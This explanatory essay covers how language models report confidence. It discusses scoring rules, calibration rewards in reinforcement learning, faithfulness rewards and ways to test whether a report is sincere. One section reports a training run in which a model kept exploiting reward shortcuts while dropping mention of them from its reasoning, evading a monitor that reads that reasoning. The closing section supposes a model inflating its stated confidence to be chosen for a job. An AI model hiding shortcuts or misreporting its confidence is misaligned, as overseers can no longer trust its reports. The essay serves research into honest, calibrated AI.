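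Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, studied a model trained to forecast news events. They trained *probes*, small classifiers that take a network's activations as input, to estimate whether each forecast was correct. The probes' estimates were much better calibrated than the percentages the model wrote, as they were for two general-purpose models.

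However, the researchers trained the probes on a record of right and wrong forecasts, so a probe can find information in the network that the model never uses. The gap between the probe's estimate and the model's stated confidence shows that a more accurate report is possible, but not necessarily that the model holds one level of confidence internally and states another.

### Why guessing pays

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, asked a model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. They argue that models keep guessing like this because the usual tests reward it.

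A typical benchmark gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". If a model has a chance p of being right, guessing earns p points on average and abstaining earns none. Even guessing someone's birthday at random earns an average of 1/365 of a point, so abstaining is never the best choice.

Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. The cautious model declines the other 40, while the guessing model answers them all and gets 10 right and 30 wrong. If only correct answers count, the guessing model ranks higher, with 70 points to 60, although the cautious model made no mistakes. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

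They propose stating a confidence target t in the instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer:

Expected score for answering = p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive only if p is greater than t, so a model should answer when its chance of being right exceeds the target and abstain otherwise.

| Target | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score at a 60% chance | Cautious model's total | Guessing model's total |
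|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 60 | 70 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.20 | 60 | 40 |
| 75% | 3 | −0.60 | 60 | −20 |
| 90% | 9 | −3.00 | 60 | −200 |

(The paper gives the penalty for a 75% target as 2, but its formula gives 3.)

A model with a 60% chance of being right should answer when the confidence target is 50% and abstain when it is 75%. Kalai and colleagues call this *behavioral calibration*. A tester can check it by repeating the questions with different targets, without asking the model for a percentage. Kalai and colleagues want established benchmarks to adopt penalties for wrong answers, because a model that does well on a separate test of honesty can still rank lower on the main leaderboards if it abstains.

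Stating the penalty is not enough if a model misjudges its chances. Barkan and colleagues' coding contracts had the same payoffs as a 50% target, and the models accepted too many because they overestimated their chances. Developers also have to use the penalty when they train and select models, not just state it in the instructions.

Better grading also doesn't give a model the facts it lacks. Kalai and colleagues expect that if 20% of the birthdays in a model's training text appear only once, the model will invent at least 20% of birthdays after initial training. A penalty for wrong answers gives developers a reason to train the model to say "I don't know" instead.

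### Paying for calibrated confidence

The same incentive exists during training. Developers often improve a model's reasoning with *reinforcement learning*, in which the model tries many answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The reward is usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-founded answer.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed the reward to include stated confidence. Their work at MIT had support from DARPA's AIQ program. They call the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards:

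Reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and q is the stated confidence. The squared term is the Brier score of a single forecast. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of being right:

| Stated confidence | Cost if right | Cost if wrong | Average cost | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
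| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

The average penalty for stating 60% is 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. Stating 100% brings no penalty when the answer is right but a full point when it is wrong, for an average of 0.40. Stating less than 60% also brings a higher average penalty than stating 60%. With the usual reward, the average reward would be 0.60 in every row.

The reward needs a correctness term as well as a calibration term, because a model can be perfectly calibrated by giving an absurd answer and stating 0%. If the reward were only −(q − c)², that answer would score 0, while an answer with a 60% chance of being right, stated as 60%, would average −0.24. With the correctness term included, a model that states its true chance p earns an average reward of p − p(1 − p), which equals p². This rises with p, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

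Not every scoring rule has this property. The logarithmic score, another common measure of forecasts, also rewards honest probabilities. But if it replaced the squared term, an honest answer with a 60% chance of being correct would earn 0.6 − 0.67 = −0.07 on average. The model would do better by giving a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0%, which would earn zero.

### What the calibration reward achieved

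Damani and colleagues trained the small model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from different paragraphs. They removed one of the two essential paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model would often lack the information it needed. They then tested it on HotpotQA questions with both paragraphs present and on six other sets of questions about trivia, science, mathematics and common sense.

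| | Untrained | Usual reward | Usual reward, plus a separate judge | Calibration reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA: accuracy | 39.7% | 63.0% | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| Calibration error | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| AUROC | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| New tasks: accuracy | 53.3% | 53.9% | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Calibration error | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| AUROC | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.68 |

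The separate judge is a second model of the same size, which the researchers trained to predict whether the answers were right.

With the usual reward, the calibration error on HotpotQA was 0.37, equal to the share of wrong answers, and the AUROC was 0.50. A model that stated 100% confidence every time would get the same results. The calibration reward nearly eliminated the calibration error and lowered accuracy by about one point.

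The model's ability to separate right answers from wrong ones improved less. Its Brier score on HotpotQA was 0.21, only slightly better than the 0.235 it would get by always stating 62.1% confidence. Much of the gain came from lowering its average confidence to a realistic level.

*Teaching AI models to say “I'm not sure”*, an announcement from MIT's electrical engineering and computer science department, reports that the method reduced calibration error by up to 90%. That matches the result on HotpotQA. On the new tasks, the error was about 54% lower than with the usual reward, but at 0.21 it was still large.

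When the researchers trained the model on 15,000 math problems instead, its calibration error on math tests was 0.10, compared with 0.26 under the usual reward, and accuracy was almost identical. Here the separate judge ranked answers better, with an AUROC of 0.78 against the trained model's 0.67. The trained model matched the judge's AUROC when it was first trained on 500 written analyses of uncertainty, but its accuracy on other subjects then fell to 43.8%, below the untrained model's 47.8%.

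The researchers' tests also showed that most of the improvement came from the reward rather than from asking the model to write about its uncertainty. With the usual reward, adding that request lowered the model's calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. Removing the written analysis from the model with the calibration reward raised its error from 0.03 to 0.09.

### Paying for sincere confidence

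Damani and colleagues' reward compares a report with the truth. Liu and colleagues, at Yale and Google Research, also rewarded models for reports that matched their intrinsic confidence, using a method called *reinforcement learning with metacognitive feedback*.

The model writes a confidence score after each sentence. The software samples further answers and measures how consistently they support that sentence. If the stated score is close enough to this intrinsic confidence, the sentence counts as faithful. The software then asks the model to predict what share of its own sentences are faithful, and scores the prediction:

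Z = 1 − (predicted share − actual share)²

Training compares several responses to each question and reinforces those with above-average rewards. If a response has an above-average reward for faithfulness, the software multiplies its advantage over the average by 1 + Z. Below-average responses don't get this multiplier, so a model can't gain by accurately predicting that it will do badly.

Suppose three of a response's four sentences are faithful, and its reward for faithfulness is 0.2 above average. If the model predicted 95%, Z is 1 − (0.95 − 0.75)² = 0.96 and the advantage rises to 0.39. If it predicted 25%, Z is 0.75 and the advantage rises to 0.35. Accurate self-prediction therefore adds a modest bonus on top of faithfulness. Other parts of the reward cover accuracy, factual calibration and format.

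The researchers trained each model on 2,000 trivia questions and tested it on ten sets of questions. Their faithfulness score runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfect:

| Model | Faithfulness | Accuracy | Brier score of intrinsic confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.60 | 31% | 0.33 |
| – trained without the bonus | 0.77 | 40% | 0.20 |
| – trained with the bonus | 0.84 | 41% | 0.26 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.54 | 55% | 0.31 |
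| – trained without the bonus | 0.51 | 59% | 0.26 |
| – trained with the bonus | 0.83 | 57% | 0.19 |
| GPT-5 | 0.61 | 69% | 0.19 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.70 | 78% | 0.15 |

Liu and colleagues report that the bonus improved results by up to 63%. That figure comes from Qwen, which was slightly less faithful when trained without the bonus than with no training. For Llama, the bonus improved faithfulness by only 9%.

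The scores for GPT-5 and Gemini are based on uncertainty expressed in words, while those for the small models are based on percentages. When another model turned the percentages into hedging phrases, the small models scored 0.82 and 0.83, still well above the larger models. But a more faithful model is not necessarily more useful, since GPT-5 answered 69% of the questions correctly and the trained Llama only 41%.

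Llama's results also show that sincerity can improve while calibration gets worse. The bonus brought its stated confidence closer to its intrinsic confidence, but its intrinsic confidence then predicted less accurately whether it was right, with a Brier score of 0.26 instead of 0.20.

A model can become more faithful by changing its answers instead of the confidence it reports. If it names Texas in 60% of its answers but states 95% confidence, it can close the gap by lowering its stated confidence to 60% or by naming Texas 95% of the time. Only the first change would warn the user that the model is unsure. The rewards for accuracy and factual calibration should discourage the second, at least on questions like those in training.

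### Does the training change only the report?

Both methods may teach a model to write better percentages without changing anything else. The evidence suggests that this objection is partly right, but that the effect is not always a problem.

Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, trained a model with a reward of 2q − q² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one, where q is the model's stated confidence. This is Damani and colleagues' reward in another form, since 1 − (q − 1)² equals 2q − q². Accuracy barely changed, from 34.5% to 35.8%, while calibration error fell from 0.383 to 0.049. The share of wrong answers with a stated confidence above 70% fell from 88.6% to 3.9%.

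The researchers then compared the model's outputs and activations before and after training. The changes were mostly at the digit that gives the confidence, and the internal representations stayed largely the same. Guo and colleagues conclude that training sharpened a signal the model already had.

The objection is therefore right about what changed, but if the fault was in the report, changing the report was the right fix. The new percentages were also informative. Their Brier score was 0.166, better than the 0.230 that always stating 35.8% would have scored.

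Training a report can also change more than the report. In another experiment, Guo and colleagues trained a model to write a special marker when its reasoning seemed unreliable:

| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No marker | 5 | −2 |
| Marker | 3.5 | 0 |

With these rewards, using the marker gives a higher expected reward when p, the chance of being right, is below 57%, where 3.5p equals 5p − 2(1 − p). This training changed the later layers of the network considerably. Average accuracy on six sets of factual questions rose from 17.7% to 28.5%, and the share of wrong answers that came with a marker rose from 38% to 59%.

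### When training teaches silence

Rewards can also make a machine's reports about itself less reliable. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes an example from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). A small training run that was not part of any released model put direct pressure on what the model wrote in its reasoning. Google checked how this affected shortcuts, which are ways of earning the reward without properly doing the task.

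Over the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning. But signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent, and the share of shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone monitoring only the reasoning would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half.

In a comparable run without access to the reasoning, the frequency of such words stayed roughly constant. This is fairly good evidence that the pressure caused the words to disappear, although it comes from one pair of runs.

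Confidence statements could become unreliable in the same way. If graders gave lower marks to answers that expressed doubt, a model could score higher by leaving the doubt out, without becoming more accurate.

One reply is that calibration rewards do not penalize a model for expressing doubt. They compare its stated confidence with whether its answer was right, which the wording cannot change. Under a squared-error penalty, a model with a 60% chance of being right loses 0.24 on average if it reports 60% confidence and 0.40 if it claims certainty.

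The reward also encourages a model to use whatever information it has. Suppose its internal signal correctly separates questions with a 90% chance of success from an equal number with a 30% chance. Stating 60% for every question would be calibrated, but the average penalty would be 0.24, compared with (0.09 + 0.21)/2 = 0.15 for stating 90% for the first group and 30% for the second.

This reply has two limits. First, the trainer can apply the reward only to questions with known answers, and the error of 0.21 on new tasks shows that the training carries over imperfectly. Second, the reward favors sincerity only if the model's intrinsic confidence is accurate. A model with an intrinsic confidence of 90% and a true success rate of 60% gets the most reward by stating 60%, which is calibrated but insincere. Liu and colleagues' reward for faithfulness would favor 90%. They acknowledge that the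 two kinds of calibration can conflict and that the better choice depends on the use.

Another reply is to keep some evidence out of training. If developers never reward or penalize a model's written reasoning, its repeated answers or the output of a probe, they can still use that evidence to check its stated confidence. Liu and colleagues trained their models on agreement among repeated answers, then measured faithfulness with the same kind of agreement. The models' high scores are therefore weaker evidence of sincerity than a match with a measure not used in training would be.

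### What would show that a report is sincere?

Good calibration doesn't show that a report of confidence is sincere, because an engineer can calibrate an insincere report. A match with a single internal measure isn't conclusive either. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), a model's activations just before its answer explained 39% of the variation in its stated confidence and 58% of the variation in a separate, calibrated measure of confidence. The two measures captured largely different parts of the internal information, so neither is obviously the one a sincere report should match.

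Stronger evidence would come from comparing a model's stated confidence with its actions. If it states 95% confidence but passes the question to a teammate who is right 70% of the time, something other than its stated confidence is guiding the choice. The same 2026 paper found that a model's decisions to abstain followed its confidence signals, and that its activations held no further information about correctness that helped predict those decisions. Those signals only modestly predicted whether the model was right. A model can therefore act consistently on mistaken confidence, like the sincere but mistaken model in the table.

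Testers can also change the evidence and check whether the report changes with it. Sarfati and colleagues removed news articles that had influenced a forecast. In 23% of the cases with a large effect, the forecast changed but the written reasoning did not. Across all cases, the size of the change in the forecast had a rank correlation of only 0.22 with the change in the reasoning, but 0.57 with the change in the probe's output. When they inserted fabricated evidence instead, the reasoning omitted its influence only 2.9% of the time. The model was therefore much better at disclosing the influence of fabricated evidence than at showing how much it had relied on evidence that was later removed.

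Contradictory confidence reports are another warning sign. If only one answer can be right, a model's confidence in its different answers should not add up to more than 100%. A model that assigns 70% to Texas in one attempt and 60% to Idaho in another cannot be calibrated about both. Damani and colleagues' model nearly met this limit on HotpotQA after training with the calibration reward, but its totals were still too high on new tasks.

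The most direct test of honesty would give a model a reason to exaggerate. Testers could ask for its confidence on the same tasks twice, once with no consequences and once after saying that the most confident system will get the job. Suppose it states 60% the first time and 85% the second, and succeeds on 60% of the tasks both times. A manager who chose between systems by comparing their stated confidence could then be misled, even though the model was perfectly calibrated in the first test.
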